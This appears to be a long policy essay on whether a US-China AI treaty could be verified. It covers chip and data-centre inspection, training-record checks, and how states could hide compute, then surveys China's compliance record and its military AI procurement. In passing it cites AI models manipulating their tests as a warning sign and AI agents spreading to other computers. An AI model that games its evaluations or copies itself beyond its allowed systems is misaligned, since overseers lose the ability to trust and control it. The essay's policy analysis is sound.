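An inspector in a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and see how the machines are connected, but he can also miss things. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways an operator could hide chips at a declared site: mixing extra chips in with the declared ones, keeping them in a secret room, or moving them during the visit to an area that the inspectors had already searched. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous access at first, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

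Network traffic helps show what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors allow only slow cables between the machines, the operator can keep serving customers but can't easily train anything large. This partly answers Sinha, because two data centres that look identical in satellite images may have measurably different traffic.

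Monitoring doesn't help as much with AI-driven research, because an AI agent that designs experiments and a chatbot that suggests recipes both run on finished models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden work. They did not think the models of August 2025 were capable enough for this to matter much. It matters more now because companies have since handed AI much more of their research.

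Chips could also produce their own evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes security features that would make a chip log its activities for confidential analysis. This would give inspectors a closer view than any other method, but both sides would have to trust the chip. China would worry that Nvidia had built in a back door for American intelligence, and Americans would worry that Huawei's chips produced false logs. Separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use could avoid some of this problem, because experts from both countries could examine them before installation.

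Training records provide another check. A developer would save copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data used between copies. The inspectors would choose some of these intervals, rerun the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results with the saved copies.

Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the whole training run. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stages and inspectors reran 60 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false stage (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code and data to fool this kind of test, and researchers still need ways to detect that.

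A developer could also keep honest records of one training run and never declare a second. To detect the second run, inspectors would have to estimate from the site's power use how much computing it could have done, then compare that with the total used in all the declared work. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also been used for undeclared work.

### Sites that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden sites. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals put more effort into supervising known sites than into discovering unknown ones. They say satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. Satellites may miss smaller data centres, and at that size there are many more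 ordinary buildings to check.

A state could also disguise a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the possibility of a seabed data centre with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. This would be extremely difficult because chips in large training runs need so much hands-on repair. A mine with its own power supply would be easier to maintain. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, since lorries could deliver equipment and staff could come and go without raising suspicion.

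Suppose China wanted to train a model secretly with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft agreement's limit. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the run in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site needs 14 megawatts. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days, but the site needs 140 megawatts.

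The table shows the same calculation at the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ operations. The last column gives how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a site of each size.

| Operations | Chips | Power | Time needed | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Easy |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 MW | 290 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
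| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 140 kW | 290 days | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 10²⁴ | 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | No duty to declare it |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the last run would take two years instead of five, because they assume the chips use a faster, less precise form of arithmetic and waste less of their capacity.

A government could secretly break the limit of 10²⁴ operations much more easily than the limit of 10²⁶. To exceed 10²⁶ within a year, it would need a site that satellites can probably see. To exceed 10²⁴, it would need about thirteen servers with eight chips each, together drawing as much electricity as three fast car chargers. Inspectors would therefore find the stricter limit much harder to enforce, even though a strict limit is supposed to be safer.

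A cheating government must also choose between a large site, which is easier to detect, and a small one, which takes longer to do the same work. Suppose American intelligence had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a site with 10,000 chips. Over the 290 days that site needed to finish, the chance of discovery would be about 63 per cent. A larger site could finish in a month, but it would be far more visible during that month. American intelligence could also start looking for either site during construction, which would take much longer than a month for the larger one.

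Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and could be trained at a hidden site with 100 chips in just under a year. The limits would therefore have to keep falling. After one year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five to give the same protection. Progress can also come suddenly. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

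The draft therefore also bans research that would reduce the computing power needed to train AI. If the ban slowed progress so that this requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, it would fall about fivefold in four years, and the same 100 chips would need almost 16 years. The limit on chips, which inspectors can partly see, would therefore last only if the ban on research also held.

### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

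Satellites cannot detect research ideas, so verifying a research ban means monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to building frontier models. Governments could track where these people work and interview them. If a well-known engineer disappeared from public life and a former colleague gave an inconsistent explanation, investigators would have reason to look further. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers and an unusual approach to AI could escape notice.

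Interviews work best when many people know the secret and some of them lie badly. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them. Whistleblower programmes need at least one person willing to talk. The draft would require countries to offer whistleblowers asylum, protect their families and help them travel safely. But even a frightened engineer in a Chinese military laboratory might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector. American employees can usually find a lawyer or a journalist, so Beijing would probably hear more about American cheating than Washington would about Chinese cheating.

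National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into computers without China's permission, and they would do so whether or not there was an agreement. But other countries can't easily check their findings, and an agency may refuse to show its evidence to avoid exposing a source.

Under the draft, a country whose intelligence pointed to a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of approval. During that time, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would work well for a site with 10,000 chips, which nobody could remove in a day. But thirteen servers would fit in a lorry, so finding them would depend largely on officials arriving before it left.

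The approval procedure has a more serious flaw. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. China could therefore veto an inspection of its own site. To remedy this, Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. Americans who doubt Chinese promises would almost certainly insist on a rule like this.

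### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers. Three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) and three use technology (security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use). Any one layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify an agreement. The table combines their assessment with estimates from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Scher and colleagues.

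| Method | What it still needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Access to factories, including Chinese ones | Feasible now |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Better ways to find small or disguised sites | Reliable above about 10 MW |
| Inspectors on site | Permission | Needs little new technology |
| Network taps and power sensors | Suitable devices, trusted computers and tests against deception | A determined state could probably get round them |
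| Checks built into chips | Secure designs that both sides trust | Two to five years of development, then time to fit or replace chips |
| Rerunning training records | Ways to spot code and data designed to deceive | Possible in part, with unsolved problems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Legal protection and safe contact | Nearly ready, but of uncertain value |
| National intelligence | Evidence that governments can share | In use now, but of uncertain value |

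The estimate for chips dates from 2024 and assumes an opponent that is competent but would suffer badly if caught. Scher and colleagues saw little progress by late 2025. They think that once a secure design exists, technicians could add it to existing chips within one or two years, provided someone knows where the chips are. Less secure versions could be ready in months.

Several weak verification methods can be strong in combination. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. Adding three technical methods with the same independent chance would raise this to 88 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because the methods tend to fail together. For example, a programme run by a few loyal officers in a military base would escape detection by both interviews and whistleblowers.

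Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often replace verification devices that don't exist yet. This makes an early agreement more technically feasible but politically harder, since one signed next year would have to let in far more foreign inspectors than one signed in 2031. Fist and colleagues are undecided about whether slowing down would be worth it, but they still want the US government to speed up work on verification. This seems wise whatever Washington decides, because the research takes years and does not commit anyone to a treaty.

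### How much certainty is enough

McGuire and Sacks ask whether the United States could verify an agreement at all, while Wagman asks whether it could verify one well enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The more a government stands to gain by cheating, the more likely detection has to be. If the gain from undetected cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a chance of detection above 50 per cent should deter a rational government. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to exceed about 91 per cent.

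By this standard, a 63 per cent chance of finding the hidden site might be enough to deter cheating when the stakes are modest, but it would not deter a government that expected a secret model to give it control of the world economy. The United States could raise the penalty, for example by threatening to cut off all advanced chips if it found a violation. But it has already restricted most of them, so it has less left to withhold.

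Wagman also wants countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would make them slow down, such as AI doing more of the research on AI, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and a sudden jump in a company's use of chips. Outsiders might notice the jump in chip use, but to detect the other signs, someone would have to work inside the laboratory or see its test results. Her proposal gives governments something more precise to negotiate than a general speed limit, though they would still need access to check for these signs.

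The strongest reply to Wagman is Hunter Ash's worry that a short violation might be enough to win, in which case no later punishment would matter. People who share this worry need to know how quickly a violation would be detected, and a high overall chance of detection won't satisfy them.

A finished model would not be enough to win, because a country would also need many more chips to run millions of copies in its economy and armed forces. The United States has far more computing power than China, and if American companies had stayed ready, they could respond to a violation with much larger training runs. This is less reassuring if AI agents can spread to other people's computers, as Amodei fears, because a hidden site would then not need to supply all the chips itself.

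War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* suggests a more modest bargain. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no cap on their size. Neither would have to slow down, but surprises would become less likely. The author thinks this could work if neither country expects a temporary lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to warn its rival. The United States is currently ahead, so when American officials say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they also give Washington a reason to reject monitoring, however well it works.

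### Chinese inspectors in American laboratories

Any inspection the United States demanded in China would probably apply in the United States too. Under the draft agreement, a company that wanted to train even a medium-sized model would have to submit all its code and training data. Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in person. They could remember what they read, even though they could not take away storage devices. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

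The objection covers national security as well as trade secrets. As War on the Rocks notes, the same group of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who only wanted to confirm the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the United States could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even a short daily report of how many chips were busy could reveal how often a company runs experiments. China could store those reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

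The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument over nuclear testing. Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but an inspector looking for a test could also spy. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate rather than a scientific finding. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

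One way to reduce the exposure is to make the evidence what the War on the Rocks author calls "filterable". Inspectors would get an answer to a narrow question, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit, and the company could check exactly what information had left the building. A computer that both countries had examined could rerun part of the training and report only whether the records matched. The author accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues also list confidentiality among the problems verification must solve.

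Another way is to let sensitive facilities rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners, as the draft does. This might satisfy the Pentagon by protecting American secrets, but China's military could claim the same exemption and use it to hide a secret programme in a military data centre, where Americans would most expect to find one.

How much harm a leak would do depends on the agreement. If both countries kept developing frontier AI and only declared their training runs, a stolen method could help a Chinese company immediately. Under a ban on larger models, the same method would be much less useful until somebody broke the ban or it ended. Fist and colleagues also point out that leading companies in both countries probably already understand many general measures of AI progress, such as how a model's abilities grow with computing power. They worry more about disclosing recent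 breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

Even American inspectors, such as the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies, are controversial. Sacks complains, according to The New Indian Express, that the American evaluator METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. If he distrusts American evaluators, he is unlikely to welcome Chinese ones. Wagman doubts that company evaluators would solve the international problem, because China would have no reason to believe reports from experts chosen by an American company.

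American companies and officials would find it easiest to accept checks that stay outside the laboratory, such as counting chips at factories and watching for large new data centres. These checks could verify an agreement to declare training runs of around 10²⁶ operations, because a site large enough for such a run would be fairly hard to hide. They couldn't verify a ban on training runs starting at 10²⁴ operations or a limit on AI-driven research. Verifying those would require inspections inside laboratories, and Americans would have to accept the same kind of inspection at home that they would want in China.

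## What past agreements show about cheating and withdrawal

Americans who oppose a binding agreement often cite history. The R Street Institute points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and concludes that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. R Street's two examples are not about China, and McGuire names no cases, so judging China's record requires comparing what it has promised with what it did afterwards.

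### Two treaties that failed

After the First World War, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The limits held for about a decade. In 1934 Japan announced that it was leaving, and it later built ships without regard to the limits. R Street argues that the other countries had spent years designing their navies around rules that Japan no longer followed, so the treaty had favoured the country most willing to abandon it.

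The treaty caused only part of that cost. Japan could have only three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had, and it had to give two years' notice before leaving. The United States had also built fewer warships than the treaty allowed, so American budgets had restrained the navy more than the treaty had. In 1934 Congress passed a law to bring the navy up to the limits.

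R Street believes that both treaties failed because violations were hard to verify and easy to commit. This doesn't fit the naval treaty very well, since an announced withdrawal doesn't need to be verified. It fits the Biological Weapons Convention much better. The convention bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but the Soviet Union began a vast secret programme immediately after signing it. South Africa and Iraq cheated too. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still has no independent body to inspect its members.

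R Street goes too far in claiming that the countries that complied "never saw the defection coming". Washington first formally reported Soviet violations in January 1984, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). That was nine years after the convention took effect and eight years before Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed. R Street's warning still applies, because a nine-year delay would make an AI agreement useless.

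It is harder to say how much the Biological Weapons Convention harmed the United States. It probably didn't deprive Americans of a weapon they would otherwise have kept, because President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The main harm was the danger created by Soviet scientists, who were turning diseases such as anthrax and plague into weapons while other countries didn't know what to prepare for.

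Other treaties could support a more hopeful view. New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data and refusing to host Russian inspectors. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that an American threat assessment found Russia had still not exceeded the treaty's central limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* credits a series of agreements with reducing both countries' warhead stockpiles, but finds that Russian compliance has deteriorated sharply.

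R Street advises signing nothing but accepts voluntary norms. It fears that talks are more likely to go beyond them with the Treasury in charge, because finance officials may want something to announce at a summit. But a country can exploit a voluntary norm as easily as a treaty, and a norm usually gives the other side no right to inspect anything. Two of the promises that Americans accuse China of breaking, on commercial hacking and nuclear tests, are informal.

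### The promise to stop commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments and armies.

The security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, to see whether their behaviour had changed. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye found more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that American security executives and government advisers concluded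 that China seemed to be keeping its word.

But the number of break-ins began to fall in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's military reforms, which brought hackers under tighter central control, to publicity about Chinese hacking, and to American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. The promise may have added little to the decline.

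FireEye's count also has limits, because the company could see only the networks it had some access to, and hackers who became better at hiding would look much like hackers who had stopped. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the agreement. In April and May 2016, three of the groups got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, although FireEye saw no theft in those cases.

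FireEye could not always tell whether hackers had broken the promise, even when it knew what they were after, because navigation software, for example, could help either an air force or a company. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups equally, since some may have been contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers.

Any improvement was temporary. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with links to China's Ministry of State Security, according to the department, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment. China denied the charges. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so Beijing may have felt it had less to lose by resuming the hacking.

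This case gives some support to McGuire, who thinks China complies when it fears being caught and punished. It also suggests that a threat works best before Washington carries it out, since the Obama administration got China's promise with sanctions it had prepared but not imposed.

### A banned gas over eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Emissions rose from 2013, although they should have fallen slowly as old foam leaked the gas.

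Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* is an account by some of the scientists who investigated. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, they traced most of the global increase in these emissions to eastern China. They didn't need to visit Chinese factories, because the wind carries the gas abroad. Monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan measured its concentration in the air, and the scientists used computer models of the weather to work out where it had come from.

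Two more papers followed in *Nature* in 2021. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used the same stations and found that emissions there had returned to their earlier level by 2019. The other paper found that global emissions had fallen rapidly, and about 60 per cent of the fall came from eastern China, according to Science News.

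Nothing in these measurements suggests that the Chinese government wanted the gas produced. More likely, companies broke the rules to save money, and officials failed to stop them until the violations drew international attention. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If the two countries agreed on common safety tests, Beijing might sign in good faith and still not know that a developer in Hangzhou had skipped half of them.

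Americans who want an agreement can take some comfort from this case, since China corrected the violation after foreigners exposed it. But six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the paper that traced them. China also gave up less by complying than it would under an AI agreement, because foam makers had legal alternatives, the gas gave China no military or strategic advantage, and insulating foam is much less valuable than a frontier model.

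### Trade rulings and trade promises

China has made far more promises about trade than about weapons. Other members of the World Trade Organization can bring a case when they think China has broken a trade promise. If China loses and does nothing, the winner can ask permission to retaliate with tariffs.

China has generally changed measures that the WTO ruled against, though sometimes slowly or in a way that left the other side dissatisfied. In 2012 it lost a case over its restrictions on foreign card-payment companies, but no American card company obtained a licence to clear domestic payments until 2020. The WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths in 2014, and China abolished them the next year. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths again, this time on grounds of national security, which shows that a country can obey a ruling and later find another way to do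 something similar.

China's record on the Phase One trade agreement, which it signed with the first Trump administration in January 2020, is worse. It bought less than 60 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall. China also promised to protect intellectual property and stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology. In October 2025, Washington opened an investigation into whether China had fully kept these commitments, according to the National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

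The US Trade Representative's office complained in April 2026 that Chinese reforms were still slow. One of its concerns was a new legal interpretation that requires prosecutors to show actual losses or illegal gains before they can treat trade secret theft as a crime. The office negotiates against China, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check China's purchases against published trade figures. China fell far short on those purchases even though violations were easy to see, perhaps because it faced no immediate penalty.

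### The alleged nuclear test

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has promised since then not to test nuclear weapons. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the State Department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). He accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavern to weaken the tremor.

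His colleague Christopher Yeaw later released some of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, China's old test site. Yeaw told diplomats in Geneva that its signal looked like a single explosion, not an earthquake or mining. He estimated the yield at about 10 tonnes, assuming nothing had muffled the blast, SpaceWar reports. If a cavern had weakened the signal by a factor of 20, the yield would have been about 200 tonnes.

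The CTBTO, which monitors the test ban, could neither confirm nor rule out the accusation. On the day DiNanno spoke, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the organisation's stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that they had picked up two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that, so the data could not show what had caused them.

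Other evidence has not settled whether China conducted a test either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of one in satellite images. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing by the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the American claim by mid-February. Chinese officials denied the accusation. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna wrongly cited Floyd's first statement as a refutation.

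Both governments gave outsiders reasons for suspicion. Trump had called in October 2025 for the United States to resume nuclear testing, and China's ambassador for disarmament called the accusation a pretext for resuming tests. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them near its own site in Nevada. If China had not tested, it could have used such stations to help show that, although it might also have refused them for fear of spying.

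The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site if it were in force. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, explain that it cannot take effect until nine more countries, including China and the United States, ratify it. Even if inspectors could visit now, the events of 2020 would be harder to investigate because so much time has passed. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for China and the United States to visit each other's nuclear sites.

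The test ban poses a serious difficulty for R Street's advice. It is still an informal promise between the United States and China because neither has ratified the treaty, so nobody has the right to check an accusation of cheating. Ratification would have given Washington a better chance of proving its case.

Some Americans believe China has already exploited their country's restraint in nuclear testing. In *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, links China's growing capability to covert tests and to the end of American testing in 1992. If China did test, it may have learned how to build better warheads while the United States held back. But the heads of the American weapons laboratories have certified every year that the American arsenal works without new tests. China has also never accepted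 a limit on the size of its arsenal, so it did not break one by expanding from roughly 200 to more than 600 warheads.

### Biological weapons and missiles

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report, which covers China's conduct in 2024, lists the country's biological research as a "compliance concern" under the Biological Weapons Convention. The report uses that term when the facts or the law remain uncertain, and "violation" when the United States has determined that one took place. It finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the convention.

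The US State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if the department has the dates right, China broke the convention for several years. China's annual declarations have never mentioned the programme, and American officials cannot tell whether China destroyed what it had made. They also worry about newer research at Chinese military medical institutions on toxins that could have uses in weapons.

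On nuclear testing, the public version of the report repeated older concerns about China's lack of transparency but listed no new problems, although the alleged explosion was then almost five years old. A former American official told CNN that the government declassified the information about 2020 later, so the secret part of the report may have contained more, but outsiders can't check this. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

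China also promised in 2000 not to help other countries develop missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. According to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022), the United States sanctioned three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying goods and technology that could help Iran, North Korea and Syria build such missiles. As with CFC-11, it is often unclear whether Beijing approved of such sales or failed to prevent them, though the effect on the other countries is much the same either way.

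### When China has complied

The table compares these promises. Its judgements about how much China sacrificed for each one are rough, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much it valued what it gave up.

| Promise | Cost of complying | Could outsiders see a violation? | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking | Moderate | Often, through security companies | Indictments, threatened sanctions | Hacking fell, but Washington later alleged violations |
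| CFC-11 | Low | Yes, from neighbouring countries | Publicity | Emissions rose, then returned to normal |
| WTO rulings | Low to moderate | Yes | Possible tariffs | Mostly complied, sometimes late |
| Phase One purchases | Moderate | Yes, in trade figures | None at first | Bought less than 60 per cent |
| Nuclear testing | High if China needed new warheads | Only larger explosions | None before the 2026 accusation | Disputed |
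| Biological weapons | Unclear | Rarely | Little beyond criticism | Probably violated in the 1980s; concerns remain |
| Missile technology | Low to moderate | Sometimes | Sanctions on companies | Some sales continued |

China complied best where cheating was visible and China either gave up little by stopping or faced a likely penalty. Visibility alone was not enough to secure the Phase One purchases, and sanctions on individual companies did not end the missile sales. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit what game theorists would expect of most governments. They also fit McGuire's emphasis on detection and punishment. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) likewise asks for agreements that the United States can verify and enforce, and for the political will to respond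 when someone breaks them.

McGuire calls China's arms control record poor, which is fair if he means that China hasn't been open. It has never acknowledged the biological programme and has refused closer monitoring of Lop Nur. His description is weaker as a claim about proven violations, because the strongest case dates from the 1980s, the nuclear accusation remains unconfirmed, and nearly all the evidence comes from the American government. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons isn't evidence for either side, since nobody outside China can tell whether it is keeping to it.

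McGuire has better evidence that China dislikes making such promises at all. He cites Chinese military strategists who regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union's concessions helped cause its decline. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese disarmament official, said in April 2026 that China had "no interest" in the nuclear talks Washington was proposing.

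This reluctance makes an agreement harder to reach, but it does not fit well with the fear that China would sign one in order to cheat. A government that expected to cheat undetected would have a strong reason to sign, because the agreement would restrain only its rival. China's refusals suggest that it expects limits to constrain it, or at least that it expects inspections to harm its interests. A dishonest government might still be glad to accept an agreement with weak inspections.

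China replies that the United States is no more reliable. Its ambassador for disarmament accuses Washington of smearing others to escape its own obligations. In 2020, Trump did withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe their armed forces.

### Which cases to count

An American official might estimate how likely China is to keep an AI agreement by asking how often it has kept similar ones, but he first has to decide which agreements are similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. An insurer faces it when a driver is young, which suggests many accidents, but lives in a quiet village, which suggests few.

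Suppose the official counts only the promises that China has clearly ended up keeping. He finds none out of three in arms control, and two out of seven, or 29 per cent, in the whole table. Among promises where cheating was easy to see and compliance either required little sacrifice or was backed by a likely penalty, he finds two out of two. In the worked example earlier, the United States should show restraint only if the chance of Chinese restraint is above 67 per cent. The official's choice of cases could therefore decide the question before he has learned anything about AI.

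How reliable China looks also depends on which cases are counted. Counting each WTO ruling as a separate case would make China look far more reliable. An analyst could also add the Soviet Union, as R Street in effect does, on the grounds that communist governments or great powers behave alike, but would then have to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention belongs in the comparison and New START does not.

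The list of known cases is unrepresentative. Successful cheating stays secret, so the real record may be worse than it looks. But governments publicise violations and rarely announce that a rival has complied, which could bias the record the other way.

The official would do better to compare particular agreements than to look for one rate for all of them. Common safety tests resemble the CFC-11 ban because private companies would do most of the cheating, but neighbouring countries couldn't detect skipped tests by measuring the air. A cap on very large training runs is more like the naval treaty, since both limit something large enough to see. A ban on AI-driven research is closest to the Biological Weapons Convention because such research is so hard to observe. The Soviet example is therefore a good reason to refuse a research ban without inspections, but a weak one for refusing a cap that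 satellites can help to check.

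## The fear that military and authoritarian uses would continue

China could keep every promise in an AI safety agreement and still use AI to guide missiles and watch dissidents. Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would prevent this. Some Americans think this is reason enough to refuse a deal, because they see little point in making Chinese AI safer if the army and police will use it anyway.

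Some people who raise this objection expect China's army to keep building AI weapons while American forces hold back. Others think Chinese laboratories would obey a civilian agreement in public and quietly pass their work to the state. Another worry is that an agreement with Beijing on "safe" AI might make its surveillance and censorship look respectable.

### What the Chinese army is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests and contracts, so outsiders can study what it wants. Much of the best work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, examines documents in which the PLA describes products it hopes to buy. It covers more than 9,000 unclassified documents from 2023 and 2024, according to *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*,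 a blog post by the security company Rescana.

China's army asked for systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, tools that recover deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. CSET thinks the army wants some of these to guard its bases and others for psychological warfare. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three CSET researchers, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, found the army testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets.

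In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Anthropic says the military is already buying systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking.

The requests show what officers want, but not whether the technology works. Rescana notes that most of them had small budgets and short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is mainly adapting existing technology. Secret programmes don't appear in public documents, so the full effort is certainly larger. But nothing in these requests suggests that the PLA is waiting for the next frontier model before it builds AI weapons.

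There is much less evidence that American forces would hold back. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed either bill. If it did, American law would restrain the military whether or not China had signed an agreement.

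### How civilian technology reaches the army

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies, universities and laboratories to work with the army and the state-owned arms industry. It includes joint research and opening military contracts to private firms. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* describes the aim as turning civilian technology into usable military equipment at short notice. Chinese law also requires organisations to help the state's intelligence work. Many Americans therefore assume that the army can obtain any knowledge a Chinese laboratory has.

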